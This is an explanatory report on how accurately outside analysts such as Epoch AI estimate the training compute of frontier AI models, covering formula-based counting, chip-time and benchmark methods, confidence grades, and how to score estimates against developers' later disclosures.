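# How accurate are outside estimates of the compute used to train frontier AI models?

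## What is training compute, and why do outsiders have to estimate it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. People write the totals with an exponent, where 1e25 FLOP means 10 to the power 25 operations. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.14e23 FLOP to train. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations every second would need about ten years to do that many.

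Researchers track training compute because it is one of the few inputs to AI progress that can be quantified, and because it has tended to rise along with model capabilities. Lawmakers also use it to set thresholds above which a model's developer has extra duties. But most leading AI companies do not publish the figure, so the public relies on estimates from people without access to the developers' records. How far to trust these estimates depends on how close earlier ones came to the figures that developers later disclosed.

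### Parameters, tokens and stages of training

A language model's training compute depends mostly on its number of parameters and the number of tokens it processes during training. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Tokens are words or parts of words, and GPT-3 processed 300 billion. Compute is roughly proportional to each quantity, so neither alone is a good guide to it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists nearly the same compute for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, 5.46e23 and 5.63e23 FLOP, although Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion. The totals are close because Chinchilla was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 325 billion.

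Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes their total size a poor guide to their training compute. These models contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters that a token passes through are the active parameters, and the rest add almost nothing to the compute. Trinity Large, an open model, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that includes a table of compute for open models, lists Trinity Large's training compute as 1.3e24 FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. An estimate based on all 400 billion parameters would be about 31 times too high.

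Training also comes in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. GPT-3's published total covers only this stage. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model produces answers, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts eight or ten operations per parameter for each token of reinforcement learning, compared with six in pretraining, because the model has to generate the text before it can learn from it. Two people can therefore give different totals for the same model and both be right, if one counted only pretraining and the other counted both stages.

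### From published totals to silence

For a few years, training compute figures were easy to find. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) listed GPT-3's compute in an appendix, along with the parameters and tokens for each model size, so anyone could redo the calculation. The figure was calculated rather than measured, and it left out attention operations, which typically made up less than 10% of the total. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) then reported measured figures for GPT-3, supplied by OpenAI, including total operations and the speed its chips reached, alongside the paper's own measurements of Google's models. The figure for Google's PaLM (2022) was also public, at 2.5e24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's.

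The change came in March 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described what the new model could do but withheld its size, hardware, training compute and the makeup of its data. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models, and said it planned to share more with third parties who could advise on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces how OpenAI has documented its later models in pieces, across system cards, launch posts and model pages. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several of the most resource-intensive models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now come without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration, which outsiders would use to calculate training compute.

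*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic count of what AI companies still publish. It scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items, nine of them about compute. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. AI21 Labs had disclosed it a year earlier (6.00e23 FLOP) but then stopped. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on all nine compute items, some of which seem harmless to disclose, such as the name of the company that supplied the computers.

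Some developers withhold their total training compute but publish enough for others to work it out. These are mostly companies that let anyone download their models' weights, or parameters. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all disclosed how much data they trained on. Since the parameter counts are also public, the compute can be calculated by multiplication. *UberWeb* includes a table of these calculations, which gives 8.6e23 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. DeepSeek also disclosed the hardware and duration of its final run, which provide a second way to calculate the compute.

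The published totals of recent years mostly belong to models well short of the frontier. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute, though they had to rely on outside estimates to identify those models. They suggest that companies have invested so heavily in compute that they now treat it as a core competitive advantage.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has recently disclosed a little more. In September 2026 it began publishing figures on how it allocates its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. On December 4 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing this put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage but judged that the question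 had become too important for secrecy, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His statement gives an upper limit for most of the 2026 models but no total for any individual model.

### Who makes the estimates

OpenAI started the practice with *AI and compute* (2018). Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez worked out the compute used to train 15 prominent systems and found that the largest training runs had been doubling in compute every 3.4 months since 2012. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations; otherwise they worked from the number of chips and the training time. They aimed to be right within a factor of two to three, and in most cases they also confirmed the figure with the people who had built the system. But an outsider who estimates a closed model's training compute now, in 2026, usually has nobody to confirm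 it with.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) extended the exercise to 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. It found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, much more slowly than OpenAI had estimated. It attributed the difference partly to OpenAI's small sample and partly to OpenAI's fitting a single trend, whereas the paper treated the largest models as following a separate one.

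Their dataset grew into the database of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI development. The database's credits include Jaime Sevilla and several of the other 2022 authors. By September 2025 it covered more than 3,000 models, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. An automated search for new releases runs every week, and staff generally add major ones within two weeks. Epoch uses the developer's compute figure when one has been published, so the database contains both disclosures and estimates, and readers have to check which kind each entry is.

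Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, let outside volunteers submit models and asked reviewers to check that the values looked reasonable, without expecting them to redo all the work. It also labeled each entry by how confident Epoch was, and defined the labels in words, by how many assumptions an estimate needed. Epoch's later documentation, *Estimation*, defines them with numbers. A Confident estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a Likely one within a factor of 10, and a Speculative one within a factor of about 31, each with 90% probability. Epoch's example of a Speculative entry is GPT-4, whose figure relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Because the labels now have numerical ranges, a later disclosure of a model's actual compute can contradict them.

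Other estimators work more informally. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data-center industry, publishes analyses of particular models and their hardware. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the internet forum LessWrong, keeps running notes in which he reasons from hardware to models: which server systems a company can get, when they will arrive, and how large a model they could serve at an acceptable price. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, for example, he puts xAI's Grok 5 at 6 trillion total parameters and asks whether the company could run it cheaply enough in early 2026. When Anthropic's ceiling for Claude became public, Nesov replied within about a day in another LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), and compared it with an earlier guess. These estimates have dates, so in principle one can score them like Epoch's, but they appear in long comment threads, and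 many concern the size of a model or a data center rather than the training total.

Our World in Data and *The Economist* have both used Epoch's database of compute estimates, and Stanford HAI based the AI models chapter of its 2026 report on a copy of Epoch's data from February of that year. The report noted that US models appear to use more compute than Chinese ones, but that nobody can fully substantiate this for recent years because the US developers have not reported their totals.

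Policy researchers rely on it more heavily. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used it to forecast how many models will exceed the compute thresholds in regulation, and expected between 103 and 306 models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Their method ties the size of other models to the size of the largest one each year. The largest in 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, which they put at 5e25 FLOP, more than a third of the 1.35e26 FLOP total for all models in the data that year. Google never published Gemini Ultra's compute, and if the estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the total for 2023 would change substantially.

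### Factor error

An estimate that is "wrong by a factor of three" has a factor error of 3. The factor error is the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller. If a developer discloses that a model took 6e24 FLOP to train, earlier estimates of 2e24 and 1.8e25 both have a factor error of 3. A perfect estimate has a factor error of 1. Factor error does not show whether the estimate was too high or too low, so one has to note the direction separately.

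In percentage terms, the first estimate is 67% too low and the second is 200% too high, although both are off by the same factor. Percentage error also has a limit of 100% for underestimates but no limit for overestimates.

Plain differences in FLOP work even worse, because models vary so much in scale. The systems that Sevilla and colleagues collected range from about 3e4 to 8e23 FLOP, or some nineteen powers of ten. Even among large language models, an error of 1e23 FLOP would be almost a third of GPT-3's compute but only 4% of PaLM's.

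Expressing errors as multiples also fits how they arise. An analyst estimates total compute by multiplying uncertain inputs, so the errors multiply too. If the parameter estimate is 1.5 times the true value and the token estimate is twice the true value, the total will be 3 times the true value. If the parameter estimate is twice the true value and the token estimate is half the true value, the errors cancel, so an estimate can be close by luck.

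Whether a factor error of 3 is large depends on how the estimate is used. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. At that rate, a factor of 3 is about nine months of growth and a factor of 10 is about nineteen. Even a Likely entry is therefore accurate enough to place a model on a chart that covers decades, but it is much less useful for deciding which of two models released within a few months of each other took more compute.

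Calculating factor error also requires knowing the true amount of compute. OpenAI has never released that figure for GPT-4, so nobody can calculate the factor error of any GPT-4 estimate. The estimates can only be compared with each other, and those based on the same secondhand report may agree closely and all be wrong.

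## How is training compute estimated from public evidence?

The method depends on what the developer has disclosed. If the numbers of parameters and training tokens are public, an analyst can calculate the number of operations that training required. If the developer has described its chips and how long they ran, the analyst can estimate how many operations they performed. For many closed models, neither set of facts is public, so analysts use test scores, reported costs or a remark comparing the model with an earlier one.

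### Counting operations

For a language model, the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek LLM, an early model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 67 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI therefore estimates its training compute at 6 × 67e9 × 2e12, or 8.0e23 FLOP.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI paper, set out this approximation, and *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, derives it step by step. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the network adds the product to a running total. This takes two operations per parameter for each token. Training then works backward through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how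 it depends on the layer's inputs. The second result is used to adjust the preceding layer. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter, bringing the total to six.

Changing the parameters afterwards adds little computation, because developers do it once for a large batch of tokens. The formula also leaves out part of the attention mechanism, in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. These comparisons take more computation per token as the text gets longer. *CWM* puts it at 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token inside it) and L is the number of layers. In a standard design, this is S/(12d) of the computation the formula counts. For a model of width 8,192 training on texts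 of 8,192 tokens, that is about 8%. With texts of 131,072 tokens, the comparisons would take more computation than everything else together, so the formula can greatly underestimate the compute for a model that does most of its training on very long texts.

*Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training across many public models, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier. If the true value is in that range, using 6 makes an estimate at most 1.2 times too high or about 1.3 times too low. Profilers, which are software tools that count operations as a program runs, are not obviously more accurate. The ones that Epoch AI tried for its 2022 guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, tended to overcount or undercount and missed some operations.

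Much larger errors come from the numbers that go into the formula. The token count has to include repeats, because a model that goes through its dataset twice uses twice the compute. The Chinese company 01.AI wrote that it had used about 3 trillion tokens for Yi-34B, which could mean either the size of the dataset or the total seen in training. Epoch AI took it as the total and got 6.1e23 FLOP. Sometimes the parameter count is a guess. Zhipu AI disclosed that it trained its GLM-4 models on 10 trillion tokens but not how many parameters they have, so Epoch used an unsourced guess of 200 billion and got 1.2e25 FLOP. If the real number is 100 billion, that estimate is twice the true figure.

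An estimate can also be off by a factor of exactly two because some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip makers count them as two.

For mixture-of-experts models, the formula uses the number of active parameters, not the total. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion for each token, and it was trained on 10.2 trillion tokens. The active parameters give an estimate of 1.3e24 FLOP, while the total would give 1.4e25, about 11 times too high. This mistake is easy to avoid when the developer publishes both numbers, but for a closed model, an outsider may have only a rumored size and not know whether it is the active or total count.

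### Working from chips and time

The chip-time method multiplies four quantities:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2020 to generate images. OpenAI said the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an NVIDIA chip, and 2,500 chip-days could mean 25 chips running for 100 days or 250 running for ten. Its peak speed is 125e12 FLOP per second, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch assumed a utilization of 0.3:

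2,500 × 125e12 × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1e21 FLOP

Epoch gives 30% to 50% as the typical utilization range for large training runs. The same calculation gives 1.1e22 FLOP at 40% and 1.35e22 at 50%. The top of the range is 1.7 times the bottom, so if the run was typical, an analyst who picks a value near the middle should be within a factor of about 1.3 of the true figure.

Some runs fall outside that range. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and the losses tend to grow as a developer spreads a model over more chips. Epoch AI's 2022 guide lists utilization of about 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, which differ by a factor of 2.3. It also cites a subjective guess of 10% for teams that make little effort to optimize. Developers rarely publish their utilization, so analysts usually have to assume a value. According to *Records*, Epoch AI's database had a training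 compute figure for 1,429 of 3,731 models but the standard measure of utilization for only 63.

The number format can matter more than utilization. Chips run much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, and OpenAI did not say which format it had used for ImageGPT. Epoch assumed 16 bits, since a large company in 2020 would probably have chosen the faster option. In the guide's table of typical hardware for 2018, the average peak speed is 1.1e14 FLOP per second at 16 bits and 9.4e12 at 32 bits, so a wrong guess for a model from that year could throw the estimate off by a factor of about 12. Data sheets can also mislead. NVIDIA's data sheet for the A100 chip includes speeds that assume sparsity, a shortcut that does not apply to training.

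Analysts can easily overstate the number of chips and the training time, because a developer may own chips that it did not use for the model, or include testing in the time it reports. Databricks trained its model DBRX on 3,072 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and described a three-month process that included evaluations and safety testing. An analyst who assumed that all the chips trained for 90 days at 40% utilization would estimate about 9.4e24 FLOP, whereas Epoch AI gets 2.6e24 by counting operations from the published active parameters and tokens. The analyst's estimate would be 3.6 times too high, mostly because nobody outside Databricks knew how much of the three months was training.

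### Do the two methods agree?

In one direct test for its 2022 guide, Epoch AI applied both methods to a few models with enough public information and found that the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

Epoch's notes on individual models contain more recent comparisons. For Meta's Llama 2-70B, the estimate is 7.7e23 FLOP from chips and hours and 8.4e23 from the operation count, a difference of 9%. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, the corresponding estimates are 1.9e25 and 1.8e25.

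The agreement between the two Nemotron estimates is mainly a check on the arithmetic, because both depend on the same token count and nearly the same formula. NVIDIA did not publish the length of the run, so Epoch AI calculated it from the number of tokens and the time each batch took. The utilization figure came from NVIDIA, and developers normally calculate utilization by counting the operations each token needs.

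Estimates from chip-hours and from counting operations can disagree when their inputs are more independent, as they did for Llama 3-70B. Meta reported 6.4 million chip-hours, from which Epoch calculated 9.8e24 FLOP by assuming 43% utilization. Counting operations gives 6.3e24, lower by a factor of 1.6. The two would match if the chips had averaged about 28% of peak speed, or if some of the reported hours had gone to something other than the final run. Epoch recorded the geometric mean, 7.9e24. That choice is hard to defend, since Meta had published both the parameters and the tokens, while the utilization was a guess. When Epoch later tested estimates based on benchmark scores, it listed 6.3e24 as the true value for the Llama 3 model of this size.

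These comparisons show that the formulas work when the inputs are good. But they all use models whose developers disclosed a lot, so they don't measure the error in an estimate whose chip count comes from a news report.

### Inferring compute from test scores

Benchmarks are standardized tests for AI models, and models with more training compute generally do better on them. Benchmark imputation uses this relationship to estimate how much training compute a model needed to reach its scores.

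The method relies on how benchmark scores rise with compute. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that combined scores on two broad test collections, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, rise fairly predictably with compute along an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Scores are close to the minimum for weak models, climb through a middle range, and level off near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same curve, written as score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts the result into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

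To estimate a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores, Epoch AI collected scores for models with known training compute and fitted a sigmoid relating score to compute for each benchmark. It then found the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score and took the median across benchmarks. When it had information about the developer's hardware, it could combine that with the result, as it did for Google's Gemini Ultra.

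A single benchmark score gives only a rough estimate of training compute. Denain (2025) reports in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch's own GPQA scores mostly have standard errors of two to four points, enough to shift the compute estimate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Below about 1e24 FLOP the benchmark is almost useless, because most models do no better than guessing. Some score far below chance, such as Yi-1.5-34B at 6%, which Denain attributes to models misunderstanding the question format. At the top of the curve, where scores level off, a large difference in compute may produce almost no difference in score too.

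The more serious problem is that developers differ in how much performance they get from the same compute. DeepSeek-V2 took about 1.0e24 FLOP to train and scored 42% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch's tests. Llama 3-70B took at least six times as much and scored 38%. An analyst who knew only the scores and used the Llama models as a guide would conclude that DeepSeek-V2 took more compute than Llama 3-70B.

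The method overestimates the compute used by efficient developers because it estimates how much the reference models would have needed to get the same score. If a developer can reach that score with a third of the compute, the estimate will be three times too high. The method also overestimates the compute used for newer models, since training methods improve over time. Denain found that recent models outperformed older ones trained with the same compute.

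Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, so that older, less efficient models would not inflate the estimates. But it expected closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be more efficient than Llama 3, so some overestimation probably remained. For the same reason, it did not estimate compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. Nearly all leading models are now reasoning models, so the method as Epoch designed it no longer covers most of the frontier.

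Epoch tested the method with cross-validation. It removed a model with known compute from the data, refitted the curves, and estimated the model's compute from its scores. In one test it removed the whole Llama 3 family at once. The factor errors below follow from Epoch's published compute figures.

| Model removed | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|
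| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6, too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1, too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9, too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5, too low |
| Llama 3 8B, whole family removed | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1, too low |
| Llama 3 70B, whole family removed | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2, too high |
| Llama 3 405B, whole family removed | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2, too high |

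The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is a decent result for a method that needs no information about the training. But the test covered only six models, all from developers that published their inputs. The method is meant for closed models, which may differ in efficiency from these six by more than the six differ from one another.

Imputed figures also distort studies of how scores depend on compute, because the estimator assumed a relationship between the two when producing them. Epoch AI advises leaving these entries out of such studies and records the estimation method so that users can filter them out.

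### Costs and comparisons with earlier models

When the only public number is an amount of money, an analyst can divide it by the hourly price of renting a chip and then apply the chip-time method. For Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral released in February 2024, Epoch AI started from a press report that training had cost less than €20 million. It took the rental price of an H100, €1.90 an hour, from a post by Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. At that price, €20 million buys about 10.5 million chip-hours. At the H100's peak speed of 989e12 FLOP per second and 30% utilization, the total is 1.1e25 FLOP.

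Estimating compute from cost requires guesses beyond the usual ones about utilization. Mistral might have paid a different price than Epoch AI assumed, and the reported cost might have covered more than the final run. Epoch also used the full €20 million, although Mistral's figure was "less than €20 million". If Mistral spent €10 million, the estimate falls by half. Vaguer statements leave more room for error. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch inferred 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, about a ninefold range.

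Developers also compare their models with earlier ones. Elon Musk wrote that xAI had finished pretraining Grok 3 with "10X more compute than Grok 2", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch puts Grok 2 at 3.0e25 FLOP, and ten times that is 3.0e26. Epoch's figure for Grok 3 is 4.6e26, about 15 times its figure for Grok 2. It based its Grok estimates on training time and available hardware as well as xAI's statements. The two Grok 3 figures do not necessarily conflict, since "10X" may be a round number and Musk was speaking only of pretraining, but they differ by a factor of 1.5 even if the Grok 2 estimate is right.

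When an estimate for one model is based on an estimate for an earlier model, any error in the first carries over to the second. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up training since. It warned that xAI's public statements are "often vague".

Comparisons with another company's model are weaker evidence still. Inflection, an AI startup, reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much training compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4e24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 1.0e25 FLOP for its previous model, Inflection-2, which performed worse, so Epoch assumed the new model took at least as much compute and used 1.0e25 as its estimate. That assumption is reasonable but not compelling, because a company can improve a model without using more compute. It is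 also unclear how Inflection knew GPT-4's compute, which OpenAI has never published.

### Epoch's confidence grades

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates as Confident, Likely or Speculative, which correspond to wide ranges of a factor of 3, 10 and about 31 in either direction. A Confident estimate of 1e25 FLOP has a range from 3.3e24 to 3e25 FLOP. For a Speculative estimate of the same size, the top of the range is about 1,000 times the bottom.

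Epoch AI grades an estimate by considering which parts are uncertain and how much they could change it. An entry can be Confident if the developer reported everything needed, or everything except utilization, because the typical utilization range of 0.3 to 0.5 has a fairly small effect. MedBERT, a medical language model, is graded Likely. Its developers trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialized circuits for faster arithmetic, and these details could change the estimate by a factor of four. Speculative entries, such as GPT-4, rest mostly on plausible ranges for facts the developer has not reported. Epoch AI also mentions leaks, benchmark scores and vague statements such as "months" of training as reasons for a Speculative grade.

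The numerical definitions date from June 19, 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, and the revisions it lists for 2025 did not change them. Previously, Confident meant that all inputs were reported and no significant assumptions were needed, Likely meant that some inputs were assumed but most key information was available, and Speculative meant that several assumptions could be wrong. The new definition depends on how much an assumption could change the result, which makes more sense because one bad guess about the number format can distort an estimate more than several small errors. The changelog does not mention any regrading of older entries, so some may still have labels that staff chose under the old definitions.

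The grade covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects whichever is most uncertain. Epoch AI notes that this is usually compute, but a model with a published compute total could still get a low grade because its dataset size is unknown. The ranges are 90% intervals, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one entry in ten, even if Epoch has judged the uncertainty perfectly.

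Epoch AI's separate list of models above 1e25 FLOP uses labels that do not match the grades. Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate "Low-precision" there and reserves "Speculative" for even less certain entries. It labels the 1.2e25 FLOP estimate for one version of GLM-4 "High-precision", explaining that the estimate comes from the parameter count and dataset size. For another version, also estimated at 1.2e25 FLOP, Epoch AI traces the parameter count in its notes to the unsourced guess of 200 billion and gives the estimate only "Likely" confidence.

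## What makes a fair comparison between an estimate and a disclosure?

A scored pair matches an outside estimate of a model's training compute with a figure that the developer itself disclosed later. Both figures have to measure the same thing, or the comparison can show a tenfold error even though nobody made a mistake. The estimate has to come first because an estimator who has seen the disclosure can copy it, and the comparison would then show no error.

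### The estimate has to come first

An estimate made after a disclosure may repeat the disclosed figure or be influenced by it. In backslashN's December 2026 thread, Vladimir Nesov lowered an earlier guess about Anthropic's Opus 4 models because the company had just published its ceiling. Only the earlier guess should be scored against the disclosure. Nesov restated that guess in the same comment, after the disclosure, so its date has to come from the older posts the comment links to.

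The rule also excludes Epoch AI's cross-validation of benchmark imputation. Epoch held out some of the data when it fitted its curves, but developers had already published the inputs that determine those models' compute, so the numbers being estimated could already be looked up.

Epoch AI's current database can't be used to measure how accurate its estimates were. When a paper reports a model's training compute, Epoch enters that figure, replacing any earlier estimate. Suppose Epoch estimates 2e25 FLOP for a new model in March and the developer publishes 5e25 in June. Someone who compares the entry with the disclosure in July will find a perfect match, even though the original estimate was too low by a factor of 2.5.

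These changes leave few public traces. In a guide published in early 2024, Epoch AI told staff to correct a value by updating its cell. Each row has a "last modified" date, but it covers the whole row, so it may reflect a new citation count rather than a new compute figure. A script saved the table to Epoch's Google Drive every month, apparently for internal use. Epoch's public changelog lists changes to the documentation and layout, not to individual models.

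The old estimate therefore has to come from a dated post or an archived copy of the data. DataHub, which hosts public datasets, has a copy of Epoch's database last updated on March 19, 2026. It includes columns for the estimation method and for lower and upper bounds, which show how Epoch reached a number and how unsure it was, where Epoch filled them in.

The safe date to use for an estimate is the day someone archived the page, because the date printed on it can be misleading. The archive date proves that the estimate existed by then, which is enough if the disclosure came later. An archived version of Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) dates from September 5, 2025, but gives March 12, 2025 as its last update. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* (2025) gives the same March date even though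 it credits Epoch data from 2026. Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026), an automatic comparison from August 30, 2026, found that the data had changed in all six datasets it checked. The main Epoch dataset had lost a data point but still had March 12, 2025 in its name.

Some models may have no estimate that predates the developer's disclosure. Epoch usually adds major models to its database within two weeks of release, so if a developer publishes its figures at launch, Epoch's first entry may already include them. A fair comparison then requires a forecast made before the release. Our World in Data and Stanford HAI both republish Epoch's figures, so the same estimate can appear in several places, but it counts only once.

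### The disclosure has to come from the developer

A press report or a leak may itself contain someone's estimate. Epoch AI based its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors that September. The documents included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch warned against treating the figures as completely reliable. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, reported their own compute spending in the documents for their January 2026 stock market listings, so those figures are first-hand.

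A developer's private statements are harder to classify. Willison (2025) quotes a note in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, says Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model". This is better than an anonymous leak because a named person attributes it to the company, but the wording is Mollick's, and it does not quite state that the total was below 1e26. It is best treated as a relayed limit, separate from anything Anthropic published. It also cannot be used to test Epoch's range for the same model, because Epoch seems to have derived that range from the training cost Anthropic gave in the same message.

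### Both figures have to measure the same thing

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) noted that there was no standardized way to measure a model's training compute, but treated the exact details as unimportant for regulation because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. The details matter more for scoring estimates, since a twofold mismatch can decide whether an estimate counts as close.

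The largest mismatch is between the final training run and a developer's total research and development compute, which also covers experiments and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Even a perfect estimate of the final runs would therefore look 4 to 10 times too low when compared with a company's total. The gap in FLOP is probably smaller than the gap in spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

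Including experiments can change which of two models used more compute. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but that developing it probably took more once experiments are included. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, gives measurement rules that leave out discarded versions and branches. Epoch's estimates of final runs likewise leave out preparatory experiments, so the final run is the natural quantity to use when scoring an estimate against a disclosure.

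If a developer uses 5e25 FLOP for pretraining and another 5e25 for reinforcement learning, a perfect estimate of pretraining alone will be half the published total. Reinforcement learning used to take a smaller share of training compute. In 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* described the compute for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, as small compared with pretraining. The one exception it gave was Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pretraining. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch allowed for extra training of 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. According to Epoch, OpenAI then put more of its effort into post-training for GPT-5.

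A company's statements may cover different stages of training. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic made its statement about its compute ceiling, and Kaplan (2026) published the company's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and this curve does not depend on reinforcement learning. The ceiling does cover reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification on Twitter.

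Some models are trained from an existing one, and an estimate and a disclosure may differ on whether to count the base model's compute. Suppose a company takes an open model that required 1e25 FLOP and trains it further with 1e24 FLOP. The company might report only its own 1e24. Epoch AI's definition includes the base model, so its total would be 1.1e25, or 11 times as much. But according to Epoch's documentation, the training time in its database excludes a previously published base model, so multiplying a model's listed hours by its number of chips could give much less than its listed compute.

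The estimate and the disclosure should also count number formats by the same rule. Epoch and the Frontier Model Forum both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. An analyst who counted it as half would report a run of 3e26 8-bit operations as 1.5e26, a twofold difference due only to the convention. But an analyst who guesses the wrong format gets the number of operations wrong, and the score should include that error. According to Nesov, older Nvidia chips are usually about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and the newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast, so an analyst who knows the chips and the training time but not the format could be off by those factors.

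To save memory, developers also discard some intermediate results and recalculate them later. The Forum doesn't count this recalculation as training compute. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, its chips perform about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, so a figure measured on the chips could be a third higher than one from the usual formula. The Forum also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, so a factor error of 1.05 is too small to interpret.

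### How much the estimator already knew

The difficulty of an estimate depends on what the developer had published when the estimator made it. If the parameter and token counts were both public, the estimator only had to multiply them together and then by six. The developer may well have used the same formula, so close agreement checks the estimator's arithmetic but is almost no evidence of how well they would do with a closed model, where they would have to infer the counts.

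If only one of the two numbers was public, the estimator had to infer the other, as Epoch did when it guessed the size of GLM-4. Almost all of the error then comes from that guess. Similarly, an analyst who knows how many chips a developer used but not for how long has to guess the duration.

For most leading models, neither the number of chips nor the length of the training run is public, so estimates can span a wide range. In estimating the cost of training GPT-4.5, Epoch put the number of H100 chips between 40,000 and 100,000, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and the length of the run between 90 and 165 days. Multiplying the low figures gives 3.6 million chip-days and multiplying the high ones gives 16.5 million, a 4.6-fold difference before any assumption about utilization. For Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video model, Epoch's estimate ranged from 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP.
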